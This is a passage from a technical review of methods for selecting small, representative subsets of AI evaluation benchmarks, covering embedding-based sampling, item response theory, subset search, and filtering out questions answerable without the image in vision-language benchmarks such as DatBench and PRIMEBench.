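Selecting items within each benchmark separately, and keeping a separate score for each, avoids the weighting problem. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 for LMMs-Eval Lite, the reduced version of their lmms-eval toolkit. Their algorithm, which they describe as greedy k-centre clustering, follows the steps of farthest point sampling. It starts with a random item, then repeatedly adds the item farthest from those already chosen. They encoded images with CLIP and text with BGE-M3, and joined the two vectors.

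Lite covers 15 benchmarks and reduces 90,223 items to 9,134. Zhang and colleagues compressed only benchmarks with more than 1,500 items. They kept all of MME, a benchmark of perception and reasoning, because its reduced scores correlated poorly with the full ones. They cut the ten benchmarks they compressed from 84,989 items to 3,900, keeping 4.6%. Flickr30k, a captioning benchmark, shrank the most, from 31,784 items to 400.

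They tested the subsets on six versions of LLaVA, an open VLM, and correlated each subset's scores with those on the full benchmark. The correlations ranged from 0.87 to 0.99 across the ten compressed benchmarks. They also tried a different encoder, a small LLaVA model, and averaged its internal vectors over all tokens. The table shows the three benchmarks where the two encoders differed most.

| Benchmark | Items kept | CLIP and BGE-M3 | Small LLaVA model |
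|---|---|---|---|
| SEED-Bench (mixed tasks) | 700 of 17,990 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Flickr30k (captions) | 400 of 31,784 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 300 of 3,088 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

Neither encoder was consistently better, so a developer could not have known in advance which to use. On four benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues compared their method, farthest point sampling, with k-means, which divides the items into clusters of similar content. Their method did clearly better on two, slightly better on one and equally well on SEED-Bench. They did not report a random baseline.

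These correlations are weak evidence by later standards. They come from six versions of one model family, so they are little guide to how the subsets would work for a different family. They are also correlations between scores, which are not comparable with Suzuki and Ozawa's correlations between ranks. Zhang and colleagues intended Lite as a low-compute signal during training and experiments, and they say it is not designed for a full comparison of model families.

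Their theoretical justification is also weaker than it sounds. They treat minimising the gap between subset and full scores as equivalent to the k-centre problem. A small covering radius limits that gap if a model performs about equally well on neighbouring items and each chosen item is weighted by the number of items it represents. With a plain average, a subset can cover every group and still give a score 17 percentage points off the full score, as in the six-point example.

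Pan and colleagues did compare farthest point sampling with random sampling, though on text-only models. They tested 100 models that were not used in the selection. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, 5% of the items chosen by farthest point sampling estimated a model's full score with an average error of 5.3 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for random sampling. With 20% of the items, the errors were 3.2 and 0.6, a proportionally smaller drop for farthest point sampling. This suggests that its error came more from a skewed mix of questions than from chance. The rankings were barely affected, with a rank similarity at 5% of 0.987 for farthest point sampling and 0.988 for random sampling, presumably because the skew moved most models' scores in the same direction. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that resemble one another much more, the two methods had similar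 score errors at 5%.

Pan and colleagues try to correct the encoder's over-reliance on wording by having a language model write out its reasoning for each question, whether right or wrong. They embed each question together with its reasoning, cluster the embeddings and keep the most central item of each cluster. At 5% of MMLU, this reduced the error to 1.2 points, slightly lower than the error from random sampling. At 5% of GPQA, which is only about ten questions, it raised the rank similarity from 0.29 to 0.43. At 20% of GPQA, random sampling did just as well.

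### Facility location

Farthest point sampling looks for the worst-covered item and ignores how many items lie around it. Facility location, a rule named after the problem of placing warehouses near their customers, counts every item. If wᵢⱼ is the similarity between items i and j, a subset S has the value

f(S) = Σᵢ maxⱼ wᵢⱼ

where i runs over all items in the pool and j over the items in S. Each item in the pool contributes its similarity to the closest chosen item, so a good subset has something similar to as many items as possible. A greedy algorithm starts with nothing and repeatedly adds the item that raises f the most. The gain from any given item can only shrink as the subset grows, and for functions of this kind the greedy result always reaches at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the highest possible value.

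The two rules choose differently from the six points. If similarity is defined as 11 minus the distance, so that all values are positive, facility location first chooses B, the point with the smallest total distance to the others. It then chooses D, which improves coverage of D, E and, slightly, F. The isolated F comes third. With room for only two items, farthest point sampling picks A and F and has nothing near D and E, while facility location picks B and D and has nothing near F. Facility location therefore adds an outlier only after the larger groups have a representative, even if the outlier is a question that tests a rare skill.

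In *Coresets Before Score Sets*, Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compared facility location with random sampling and twelve other methods on text-only models. They collected the answers of 18 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to 61,498 prompts from 35 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding, following instructions and using tools. They used an embedding model to turn each prompt, together with its reference answer or other grading information, into a vector. The similarity of two items was the cosine between their vectors, with negative values set to zero. Items from different benchmarks also had a similarity of zero, so that an item could represent only items from its own benchmark.

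The subsets had only 70 to 200 prompts. An 80-prompt subset has just over two prompts per benchmark on average. The table gives relative errors, so estimating a true score of 60 as 63 is a 5% error.

| Method | Overall score, 80 prompts | Score per ability, 80 prompts | Overall score, 200 prompts | Score per ability, 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 8.4% | 21.3% | 7.9% | 17.4% |
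| Farthest point sampling | 13.9% | 29.0% | 10.6% | 15.0% |
| k-means clustering | 8.0% | 25.4% | 6.1% | 14.1% |
| Facility location | 5.0% | 14.1% | 5.3% | 11.3% |

Facility location had the smallest error in every column of this table. Farthest point sampling did worse than random sampling in three of the four, even though it used the same embeddings. These results agree with Pan and colleagues' results on MMLU and suggest that, for estimating scores, representing the crowded regions of the embedding space matters more than reaching its edges. The errors per ability are much larger than the overall errors because, in the overall score, an overestimate in coding can cancel an underestimate in mathematics. Even with 200 prompts chosen by facility location, the estimate for a true ability score of 60 would typically be off by about seven points.

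Benchmark size may have affected the random baseline here too, though less than in ResampledBench. Yao and colleagues average the chosen prompts within each benchmark before averaging over benchmarks, so a large benchmark cannot dominate the final score. But MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro contain 42% of all the prompts. If the random baseline drew from the whole pool, about 34 of its 80 prompts would come from those two, and it would usually miss small benchmarks such as AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 prompts per year. Facility location still beat random sampling comfortably when Yao and colleagues removed the separation between benchmarks, so that separation is not the main reason for its advantage. A random draw with a fixed number of prompts per benchmark would be a stronger baseline.

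The method also uses some model results. Yao and colleagues keep only the strongest similarities for each item, so that one central item doesn't seem similar to everything. They set the cut-off using the scores of 12 models and tested on the remaining six, rotating the groups so that each model was tested once. Setting this single number takes far less data than learning something about every item, but a developer with a new benchmark would have to guess it or borrow it from elsewhere. It isn't yet known whether the advantage carries over to VLMs, since image embeddings bring difficulties that text-only prompts don't.

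### Selecting by a model's internal activity

*EffiEval* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) selects items by a model's neuron activity rather than by their content, though it is sometimes grouped with these methods because it doesn't need a table of earlier scores. It runs one text-only language model, the indicator, on every item and records which neurons contribute strongly to the answer. It then repeatedly adds the item that activates the most neurons not yet covered. The method does not depend on whether the indicator's answers are right, but it requires one complete run of the indicator and access to its internals.

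Wang and colleagues tested the subsets on 17 models. With 100 items from GSM8K, Kendall's τ between the subset and full rankings was 0.96, against 0.87 for random sampling. With 100 items from MMLU, it was 0.89, against 0.86 for random sampling. On both benchmarks, clustering the question embeddings did about as well as random sampling, which they call a strong baseline.

Whether the method beats random sampling can depend on the indicator model. With 2,082 items from MMLU, using Llama 3.1 8B as the indicator gave a τ of 0.985, compared with 0.968 for random sampling. With Qwen2.5 7B, a model of similar size, τ fell to 0.888 and the average score error rose from about 1 point to 11. Wang and colleagues found that some of the questions selected with the Qwen models were so easy that they did not separate the 17 models.

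## How can a subset be chosen from earlier models' answers?

If several models have already answered every item in a benchmark, their score matrix shows which items separate strong models from weak ones, something the items' wording and images can't show. Benchmarks with a public leaderboard often have such a matrix, sometimes covering thousands of models. For a new benchmark, someone first has to pay to run several models on every item.

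### Variance and correlation with ability

The simplest measure of an item is the variance of its scores across the models. If a share p of the models answer it correctly, the variance is p(1 − p). An item that half of the models solve has a variance of 0.25, the highest possible, and one that 90% solve has a variance of 0.09. An item that every model solves has a variance of 0. It adds the same amount to every total, so a developer can drop it without changing the models' ranking.

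Variance does not depend on which models solve the item. The point-biserial correlation does, because it compares the models that answered correctly with those that didn't:

r = ((M₁ − M₀) / s) × √(p(1 − p))

M₁ is the mean overall score of the models that got the item right, M₀ is the mean for those that got it wrong, and s is the standard deviation of the overall scores across all models. If six models have overall scores of 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, s is 17.1.

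| Models that solve the item | Variance | Point-biserial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The top three | 0.25 | +0.88 |
| The bottom three | 0.25 | −0.88 |
| Those scoring 50, 70 and 90 | 0.25 | +0.29 |
| Only the best | 0.14 | +0.65 |
| All six | 0 | undefined |

The first three items have the same variance but very different correlations. A strongly negative correlation may mean that the reference answer is wrong or that the weaker models saw the question during training.

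The item that only the best model solves has a lower correlation than the item that the top three solve, even though only the first item separates the two best models. The difference grows with the number of models. With 27 evenly spaced models, an item that only the best one solves has a correlation of 0.33, while an item that the top 13 solve has a correlation of 0.87. A subset of the items with the highest correlations may therefore separate strong models from weak ones well but order the leaders poorly.

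The correlation also depends on what the overall score measures. If most of a benchmark tests reading, a sound counting item may have a low correlation because models that read text well do not always count well. Since the method scores each item separately, it also gives two copies of a good item the same high value and keeps both.

### Anchor points

Anchor points deal with this kind of duplication. An anchor point is an item that represents a group of items that earlier models answered in much the same way. Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, adapted the idea from a method for classification tasks that grouped items by the models' confidence in the right answer. Their version needs only right and wrong answers. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) sets out the procedure for 100 anchors:

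1. Write each item as a row of ones and zeros, with one entry for each earlier model.
2. Use k-means clustering to sort the items into 100 groups with similar rows.
3. In each group, choose the item closest to the group's average.
4. Give that item a weight equal to the group's share of all items.

A new model answers only the anchors, and its estimated score is the total weight of the anchors it gets right. The weights make large groups count for more than small ones, as with the six points in the previous section.

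The estimate is good if the new model also tends to get the items in a group right or wrong together. With few earlier models, many items match by coincidence. Six models can produce only 64 different patterns of right and wrong answers, so a benchmark of 1,000 items must contain many identical rows, even if the items test different things. More models make coincidences rarer, but the rows get longer and the distances between them become less informative. The old patterns may also not hold for a new kind of model.

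### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) replaces these long rows with a few numbers per item. It comes from educational testing, where it supports exams such as the GRE. In the two-parameter version, which Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory*, take as their starting point, the probability that a model answers an item correctly is

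P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The larger a is, the more steeply this chance rises as ability increases. Software estimates all these values together by finding those that best fit the observed answers. The formula lets the chance of success fall toward zero for very weak models, but guessing alone gets some multiple-choice items right, so a three-parameter version adds a minimum chance.

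Once the parameters are known, Fisher information measures how much an item's answer helps to pin down a model's ability:

I = a² × P(1 − P)

P(1 − P) has the same form as the variance above, but here P is one model's chance of answering one item correctly. The information therefore depends on how close the item's difficulty is to the model's ability.

| Ability minus difficulty | Information when a = 1.5 | Information when a = 3 |
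|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) points out that discrimination raises information most when an item's difficulty is close to the model's ability. When the difficulty is two units below the ability, the more discriminating of the two items is less useful, because the model is almost certain to get it right. Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the estimated ability is one divided by the square root of the total. One hundred items with information of 0.56 each give a standard error of 0.13, while one hundred with 0.10 each give about 0.31.

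The best items for a weak model are therefore not the best ones for a strong model. An adaptive test chooses each new item based on the model's answers so far. Polo and colleagues tried this on the MMLU exam questions. It improved their estimates, but their implementation took more than five minutes to run. Models also answer different items in an adaptive test, so their raw percentages are not comparable. A fixed subset avoids that problem but needs items of many difficulties.

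### How tinyBenchmarks estimates a full score

Polo and colleagues used IRT both to choose items and to estimate a model's score on the rest. They worked with text-only models and represented each model by several abilities instead of one, trying between 2 and 15. They grouped items by their fitted parameters rather than by their patterns of right and wrong answers, and took one anchor from each group.

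To estimate a score, they find the abilities that best explain a new model's answers to the anchors. They then use the fitted formula to predict the model's chance of success on every item it has not attempted, and average these chances with the actual answers. On MMLU, 100 anchors are 0.7% of the 14,042 items, so predictions make up more than 99% of this average. If IRT describes the model badly, the estimate will be wrong, and a few more anchors will hardly help.

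They therefore combine the IRT estimate with the simple weighted score on the anchors:

final estimate = λ × anchor estimate + (1 − λ) × IRT estimate, where λ = e² / (v + e²)

Here e is the typical error of the IRT estimate, which Polo and colleagues measure on earlier models, and v is the variance of the anchor estimate. Suppose e is 2 percentage points and a single answer has a variance of 0.2. To get v, they divide that variance by four, because they assume anchors halve the random error, and then by the number of anchors. With 100 anchors, λ is 0.44, so the two estimates count about equally. With 400 anchors, λ is 0.76, so the anchor estimate, which uses the model's actual answers, counts for more.

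They tested the method with 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks with about 29,000 items. They used three quarters of the models to choose the anchors and fit the parameters, and held out the rest for testing. With 100 items per benchmark, the average error was about 2 percentage points. On MMLU, the error exceeded 4 points for only one model, which was extremely weak.

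Another test covered 40 models specialised in fields such as coding, biology and finance. Anchors chosen directly from earlier models' right and wrong answers were noticeably less accurate for these models, presumably because a specialist can get one item in a group right and another wrong when general models get both right or both wrong. The IRT anchors lost only a little accuracy.

Going from 14,042 items to 100 is a 140-fold reduction, but random sampling alone achieves most of it. On the leaderboard as a whole, about 400 random items per benchmark, spread evenly over subjects where a benchmark has them, matched the full method with 100. MMLU needed somewhat more than 400. This is roughly what we would expect statistically, since for a model that gets 60% right, the average error is about 3.9 points with 100 random items and 2 points with 400. Anchors and IRT together therefore need about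 a quarter as many items as random sampling. This helps when each answer is expensive, but a developer who can run 400 items per benchmark may not need the more complex method.

### Searching for whole subsets

Instead of clustering, which only indirectly leads to accurate scores, a developer can try many subsets and keep the one that best reproduces the earlier models' full scores. In *Towards Optimal Evaluation Efficiency for Large Language Models*, Li and Xiong (2025) did this both by drawing up to 100 random subsets and keeping the best, and by simulated annealing, which starts from a random subset and replaces one item at a time. Simulated annealing always accepts a replacement that improves the subset. It sometimes accepts one that makes the subset worse, though less often as the search goes on, so that it doesn't settle too early on a subset that no single replacement would improve.

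They compared these methods with clustering on three text-only benchmarks, keeping between about 5% and 40% of the items. The searches and ordinary random sampling had smaller errors than clustering, although single random draws were unstable. This seems to conflict with Polo and colleagues' results, but Li and Xiong used much larger subsets, and their clustering did not use IRT to correct the scores. Even 5% of MMLU is about 700 items, which is enough for random sampling to work well.

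*Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, not the group behind EffiEval) presents EssenceBench, which uses a more elaborate search. The method first removes items that closely resemble an earlier item, either in their text or in which models solve them. A genetic algorithm then starts with random subsets. For each subset, it fits a smooth curve that predicts a model's full score from its subset score, and it measures the prediction error. It then forms new subsets by combining items from pairs of subsets with the lowest prediction errors and making a few random changes. This process repeats for many generations.

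After each search, EssenceBench estimates how much each item contributes to the predictions of the best subsets. It forms one group of items with high contributions, one of items with low contributions and one of randomly chosen items. It then runs the search again within each group and continues with the group that gives the smallest error. The low-contribution and random groups may contain useful items that the first search missed.

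Wang and colleagues compared EssenceBench with MetaBench, an earlier method based on IRT and Fisher information, and with random selection. In HellaSwag, one of the benchmarks they used, models pick the most sensible continuation of a short text. The table gives the root-mean-square error, in percentage points, of the predicted full-benchmark scores.

| Benchmark and subset size | Random | MetaBench | EssenceBench |
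|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 50 items | 3.69 | 3.53 | 2.77 |
| GSM8K, 500 items | 1.04 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| HellaSwag, 50 items | 2.57 | 2.43 | 2.26 |
| HellaSwag, 500 items | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| MMLU, 50 items | 3.50 | 2.43 | 2.41 |
| MMLU, 500 items | 1.17 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

The random baseline is stronger than a single random draw because Wang and colleagues also fit a curve to the random subsets and keep the subset with the lowest error. A single draw of 50 items would have a standard error of about 7 points for a model that solves half of them, twice the figure in the table. EssenceBench still does better than this baseline at every size, and its relative advantage is larger with 500 items than with 50. On GSM8K, most of that advantage at larger sizes comes from the basic search. Grouping items by their contribution made almost no difference beyond about 400 items.

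The abstract overstates one ranking result. It states that 95% of models stay within 5% of their original position on HellaSwag when the subset is 200 times smaller than the full benchmark, or about 50 items. In the detailed results, 73.8% of models stay within 5%, and 94.6% stay within 10%. With 400 items, every model stays within 5%.

A search of this kind needs results from many models. If only a few dozen are available, a large benchmark will contain an enormous number of subsets that match all the known scores almost perfectly, mostly by coincidence. A thorough search would easily find such a subset, but it might match the next model's score no better than a randomly drawn one.

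### DatBench

Researchers usually have complete results for only a few dozen VLMs. For DatBench, the suite described in *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, Joshi and colleagues therefore chose the point-biserial correlation, which has no settings to tune. They ran 27 VLMs of 1 to 10 billion parameters on 33 datasets, grouped into nine capabilities such as reading charts, counting, and finding the object that a phrase describes. They removed faulty items and those that models could solve without the image, then ranked the rest by correlation and kept the highest.

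An item that all 27 models fail has no variance, so this rule would never select it. But such items may distinguish between future models, so Joshi and colleagues reserve up to 20% of each subset for unsolved items that a stronger model has judged valid.

Their main evidence for the selection method is a measure they call total discriminative power, the sum of the items' point-biserial correlations. In their example, document understanding, the best 40% of items supply about 90% of the total, while a random 40% supply about 40%. However, they choose items by the same quantity that they add up, so their selection is bound to beat random sampling. Ten items with made-up correlations show the effect:

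0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0, −0.1, −0.1

The first four items add up to 2.0, or 91% of the total of 2.2, whereas four random items would contribute 40% on average. The first seven reach 109%, because the last two items bring the total down. Joshi and colleagues' curve has the same shape, with a peak above 100% when they keep about 75% of the items. Shuffling the ten values among the items would give exactly the same curve, so the curve shows that correlations vary a lot between items, but not that the chosen items would separate other models equally well.

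Joshi and colleagues also compared how well selected and random subsets preserve the ranking of the models. Both quickly reached high rank correlations. The researchers argue that this test is too easy, since their models fall into clear tiers and almost any items can separate a 1-billion-parameter model from an 8-billion-parameter one. That criticism is fair, but if a random subset ranks the models about as well, selection has to improve something else to be useful, such as the reliability of comparisons between models of similar strength. A direct test would count how often each kind of subset puts pairs of similarly strong models in the right order.

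The saving in computation is easier to verify. Running one model on the original datasets took between 9 and 175 hours on an H100, and a 4-billion-parameter thinking model took the longest. DatBench is 13 times faster on average across the nine capabilities, and up to 50 times faster. At the average speedup, the 175-hour run would take about 13 hours.

The subset that keeps 90% of the discriminative power contains 40% of the items, so it would make an evaluation only about 2.5 times faster if all items take equally long. The released subsets must be much smaller than that to reach this speedup, though cleaning probably accounts for part of it. For spatial reasoning, DatBench and the full cleaned collection give the same scores, such as 27.5 on both for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which suggests that the selection step removed nothing there. About 3,300 of the 8,462 original items remain after cleaning,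 fewer than the subset size of 5,000 that Joshi and colleagues use in an appendix.

### Fitting IRT with few models

Joshi and colleagues decided against IRT because they think a stable fit typically needs results from hundreds of diverse models. With fewer, they argue, the estimates depend too much on the settings of the fitting software. This concern is reasonable because with 27 models and 1,000 items, for example, each item's difficulty and discrimination are estimated from only 27 answers. If every model solves an item, we can tell that it is easy but not how easy, so the estimate of its difficulty depends on the software's built-in assumptions.

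The same shortage of data also affects the point-biserial correlation, even though it has no settings. An item unrelated to ability will still have a correlation above 0.38 over 27 models about one time in 40. Among 10,000 such items, about 250 would look moderately useful by chance, and a method that keeps the items with the highest correlations would tend to pick them.

Polo and colleagues did fit IRT with few models. One of their test suites was HELM, a collection of ten text benchmarks for which they had complete results from only 30 models. When they split the models at random, they fitted the parameters on about 27 at a time, the same number as in DatBench. With 100 items per benchmark, their best methods had an average error of about 2%. A useful estimate is therefore possible with so few models, but the item parameters may still have been inaccurate. The final formula gives more weight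 to the actual answers when the IRT predictions are poor, so it can compensate for a bad fit.

The results of Uebayashi and colleagues are less encouraging for standard IRT. They used 24 VLMs (23 on SEED-Bench) and created faulty items in three benchmarks by swapping images or texts between questions. They selected 10% of the items and compared the resulting model ranking with the ranking on the original benchmark. The table gives mean Spearman correlations.

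| Benchmark | Random | Standard IRT | tinyBenchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| MathVista | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| SEED-Bench | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.69 |

Neither IRT method beat random sampling on any of the three benchmarks. On MMMU, the correlation for standard IRT fell from 0.50 to 0.12 when the subset grew from 10% to 50% of the items. More items should normally help, so the problem was probably the fitted parameters or how the method used them.

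A small number of models cannot be the whole explanation, though. With the same models, Uebayashi and colleagues' version of IRT, which has separate terms for the image and the text, reached correlations of 0.81 to 0.96. It also used more data, because each model answered the questions with and without the image and the text. The contamination also makes their test harder than selecting items for DatBench, since Joshi and colleagues remove many faulty items before they select any. Joshi and colleagues compare their selection only with random sampling. Fitting standard IRT to the same cleaned items, and testing both methods on VLMs not used in the selection, would show whether the simpler measure is better with 27 models.

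## How are questions that do not need the image kept out?

The selection methods described so far all try to reproduce the results of the full suite. If models can answer many of its questions without looking at the image, the suite's ranking partly measures language skill, and a good subset will preserve that too. Suppose that 70 of a suite's 100 items are blind-solvable, meaning that models can answer them correctly without the image. Two models get these numbers of items right:

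| Model | 70 blind-solvable items | 30 items that need the image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, better at language | 63 | 15 | 78 |
| B, better at vision | 49 | 24 | 73 |

Model A leads on the full suite and will usually lead on a subset with the same mix of items, even though B is the better choice for anyone who needs a model to read images. Selecting items by earlier models' answers can strengthen this effect, because the point-biserial correlation is high for items that track the overall score, and that score depends mostly on blind-solvable items here. Measuring ranking fidelity does not reveal the problem, because it compares the subset with a suite that has the same fault, so developers have to remove blind-solvable items before selecting the subset.

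### Running models on the text alone

Curators usually give models the question without its image and remove the items that too many of them get right. MMStar's curators used this text-only filtering in 2024, alongside the human review described earlier. Ok and colleagues say MMStar's text-only filtering inspired their own filter.

For DatBench, Joshi and colleagues ran all 27 of their VLMs on the questions without the images. Some questions can be answered this way because they need only general knowledge, such as the one about the stages of a mosquito's development. Others have a typical answer, such as a toilet being white. A few contain everything needed to work out the answer, such as a MathVision item that asks how often the digit 2 appears when someone writes the numbers from 1 to 30.

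It is hard to decide how many correct answers without the image should disqualify an item. If 27 models guess at random on a four-option item, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (3/4)²⁷, or 99.96%. Removing every item that even one model solved would therefore remove nearly all multiple-choice items. Joshi and colleagues use that strict rule only for open-ended items, where they consider a lucky guess very unlikely. They set higher thresholds for multiple-choice items and for counting items, where the answer is often a small number. In their general category, which is mostly VQAv2, the filter discarded 72.07% of the items.

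That figure depends heavily on the rule. Ok and colleagues call an item blind-solvable if the models they ran without images, about a dozen of their 30, reach a mean score of at least two thirds. By that rule, 59,226 of VQAv2's 214,354 items (28%) are blind-solvable, whereas Joshi and colleagues put the share at over 70%. The threshold is probably the main reason for the gap, though the models and prompts also differ. VQAv2 is open-ended, but many of its answers, such as "yes" or "white", are easy to guess, so at least one of 27 models will often be right by luck.

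A strict filter also makes the remaining items less typical. It removes photographs of white toilets and keeps those of pink ones, so the usual answer is wrong more often than in ordinary photographs. This makes the benchmark a tougher test of whether a model uses the image, but the score no longer estimates the model's accuracy on everyday pictures.

Joshi and colleagues also measured how far accuracy falls without the image. It falls by 60.2 points for counting and 42.3 for grounding (finding the object that a phrase describes), but only by 14.9 for spatial reasoning and 13.0 for mathematics. They conclude that the last two rely heavily on language. This is plausible for mathematics, since the models typically score around 30% on the original datasets and so keep more than half of that without the image. It isn't plausible for spatial reasoning, where the drop is small because the test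 is hard. Most models score between 7% and 26% on the original spatial datasets, so a fall of 14.9 points could be nearly all of a typical model's score.

### Answer options

Multiple-choice options can give away an answer even when the question does not. Joshi and colleagues therefore remove the options where possible and have a language model, Qwen3-30B, judge whether each model's free-form answer means the same as the reference answer. On AI2D, this reduced the 27 models' average accuracy from 77.56% to 40.53%.

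Guessing explains less than half of that drop. If a model can answer 40.5% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, it should score about 55%, not 78%. The remaining 22 points must have other causes. Options let a model rule out implausible answers or recognise a term it would not have produced on its own, and both inflate the multiple-choice score. But some questions may be unclear without their options, and the judge may reject a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly, which would make the open-ended score too low.

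Joshi and colleagues kept the answer options for questions that make no sense without them. LogicVista, for example, has questions about which picture comes next in a sequence. In MMBench and MME-RealWorld, a collection of high-resolution scenes, the options often show what kind of answer is expected. For these questions they used circular evaluation, which counts an item as correct only if the model answers it correctly under every rotation of the options. With four options, a model that guesses afresh each time succeeds on 1 item in 256 instead of 1 in 4.

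### A model as judge of faulty items

Some items are useless for a different reason, such as a wrong reference answer or an image too blurred to show the relevant object. Joshi and colleagues look for these among the items that all 27 models fail. They give each item and its reference answer to GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, and discard the item if GPT-5.2 classifies it as ambiguous, wrongly labelled or too low in resolution.

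The order of the cleaning steps matters. When an ordinary four-option item has a wrong reference answer, at least one of the 27 models will almost always choose that answer by chance, so the item never reaches the judge. Open-ended answers and circular evaluation make these chance matches much rarer.

The judge discarded 3,560 of the spatial items (42.07%). It marked 3,285 of these as ambiguous, 2,639 as wrongly labelled and 1,775 as too low in resolution, often giving one item several marks. Joshi and colleagues attribute the discards mainly to low resolution, but the judge marked ambiguity far more often. Almost all the discarded items come from the driving and video-monitoring parts of MME-RealWorld.

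It is hard to know how many of these decisions were right. The judge rejected 86% of the spatial items it examined, compared with 43% of those from MathVision. The spatial items may be much worse, or the judge may not have perceived the images well enough. If GPT-5.2 cannot make out a distant road sign, it cannot reliably tell an impossible question from a very hard one. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may discard valid difficult items, and they accept the loss because they have more items than they need. The loss matters more for evaluating future models, since the items most at risk are those that only a model with better visual perception than the judge could solve. Having people check a few hundred rejected items would show how often the judge discards valid ones.

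### PRIMEBench's cleaning stage

Ok and colleagues clean all 43 of their benchmarks before choosing a subset, which they call PRIMEBench. They remove items that models can answer without the image and items that every model gets right with it. They keep items that every model gets wrong, in case later models solve them. They do not use a judge, so wrongly labelled items stay in at this stage. The "removed" column below counts items removed by either filter.

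| Benchmark | Items | Blind-solvable | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 4,241 | 3,244 | 3,321 | 78.3% |
| POPE | 9,000 | 4,500 | 6,831 | 75.9% |
| AI2D | 3,088 | 1,635 | 1,672 | 54.1% |
| VQAv2 | 214,354 | 59,226 | 75,349 | 35.2% |
| MMMU | 900 | 264 | 268 | 29.8% |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 162 | 172 | 9.9% |
| DocVQA | 5,349 | 107 | 119 | 2.2% |
| All 43 benchmarks | 386,324 | 84,416 | 115,916 | 30.0% |

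Items that can be solved without the image make up 22% of the total, and the other filter raises the share removed to 30.0%. VQAv2 accounts for almost two thirds of the removed items. Without VQAv2, the share removed would be 24%.

ScienceQA loses the largest share of its questions, 78.3%, but that figure doesn't measure how often its images are unnecessary. Only some of its school-science questions have an image. The rest are complete as text, so a model that answers them isn't exploiting a shortcut. Removing them is still reasonable, because they don't test vision.

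A low figure for blind-solvable items can also be misleading. Ok and colleagues report none in MathVista because they had too few image-free scores to apply the filter to it. The same is true of OlympiadBench, CharXiv and several captioning and open-ended benchmarks. Some of these benchmarks may contain many items that a language model could solve without the image.

### What happened to POPE?

POPE tests hallucination with yes-or-no questions about whether a particular object is in the picture. Exactly half of its items, 4,500 of 9,000, count as blind-solvable. This is probably a result of the yes-or-no format, not of models working out what the photographs show without seeing them.

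A shared default answer explains the number much better than random guessing does. Without an image, most of the models may answer "no" every time. POPE is usually described as balanced between yes and no answers, so a model that always gave the same answer would be right on exactly 4,500 of its 9,000 items. If twelve models guessed independently, at least eight would match the reference answer on about 19% of yes/no items, or some 1,700 of POPE's. On four-option items, the figure is only 0.3%, so a fixed threshold of two thirds is much less safe for yes/no questions.

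If that is what happened, the filter removed every item with one of the two answers. The other filter then removed 2,331 of the remaining 4,500 items because all models got them right. The 2,169 items left would all have the same answer, so a model that always gave that answer would score 100% without using the image. If the default was "no", the cleaned test would ask only about objects that are in the picture, and it could no longer detect when a model reports an object that isn't there.

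This is an inference from the counts, since Ok and colleagues do not report the answers to the removed items. Anyone with the item list could check it by counting the yes and no answers among the 2,169. The general problem is that the filter examines items one at a time. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on a balanced yes/no test, which is no better than chance, so there is nothing to correct, but the filter treats the half it gets right as solved without the image. A safer filter would first check whether accuracy without images is above chance on the whole benchmark, and would keep the proportions of the answers the same when removing items.

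### Splitting ability into parts

Filtering classifies an item as either blind-solvable or not, but the text may only make an item somewhat easier. To measure this, Uebayashi and colleagues extend item response theory (IRT), the statistical model of ability and difficulty described in the previous section. Each model answers each item in four formats: with the image and the question, with the image only, with the question only, and with neither. In the last format, the model has only the instructions and any answer options.

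Their first version, M2IRT, splits a model's ability θ and an item's difficulty b into four parts. If v is 1 when the model sees the image and 0 otherwise, and t is the same for the question text, then

θ(v,t) = θ_base + v·θ_image + t·θ_text + v·t·θ_cross

b(v,t) = b_base − v·b_image − t·b_text − v·t·b_cross

The "cross" terms apply only when the model has both inputs. Difficulty has minus signs because each input can make the item easier. What Uebayashi and colleagues call cross-modal difficulty, b_cross, is therefore the extra help that comes from having the image and text together. An item's discrimination, a, is a sum of four parts in the same way as ability. The chance of a correct answer then follows the usual IRT curve:

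P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(v,t) × (θ(v,t) − b(v,t))))

An example with made-up values shows what the extra formats reveal. Suppose a model has an image ability of 0.5, a text ability of 1, a cross-modal ability of 0.5 and a base ability of 0. Two items both have a base difficulty of 4 and a discrimination of 1. For the first item, the image and the text each reduce the difficulty by 0.5, and combining them reduces it by another 2. For the second, the text alone reduces the difficulty by 3 and the image does not help.

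| What the model sees | Item that needs both inputs | Item that the text gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 2% |
| Image only | 5% | 3% |
| Text only | 8% | 50% |
| Image and text | 73% | 73% |

The text-only format separates questions that need the image from those that don't, which look identical in the normal format. For example, one MMMU question that needs the image shows a graph of a duck's velocity and asks when the duck stopped moving forward. Another MMMU question asks which lines give an impression of calm, like those of the ocean and open prairies. The answer, horizontal lines, is fairly obvious without the figure.

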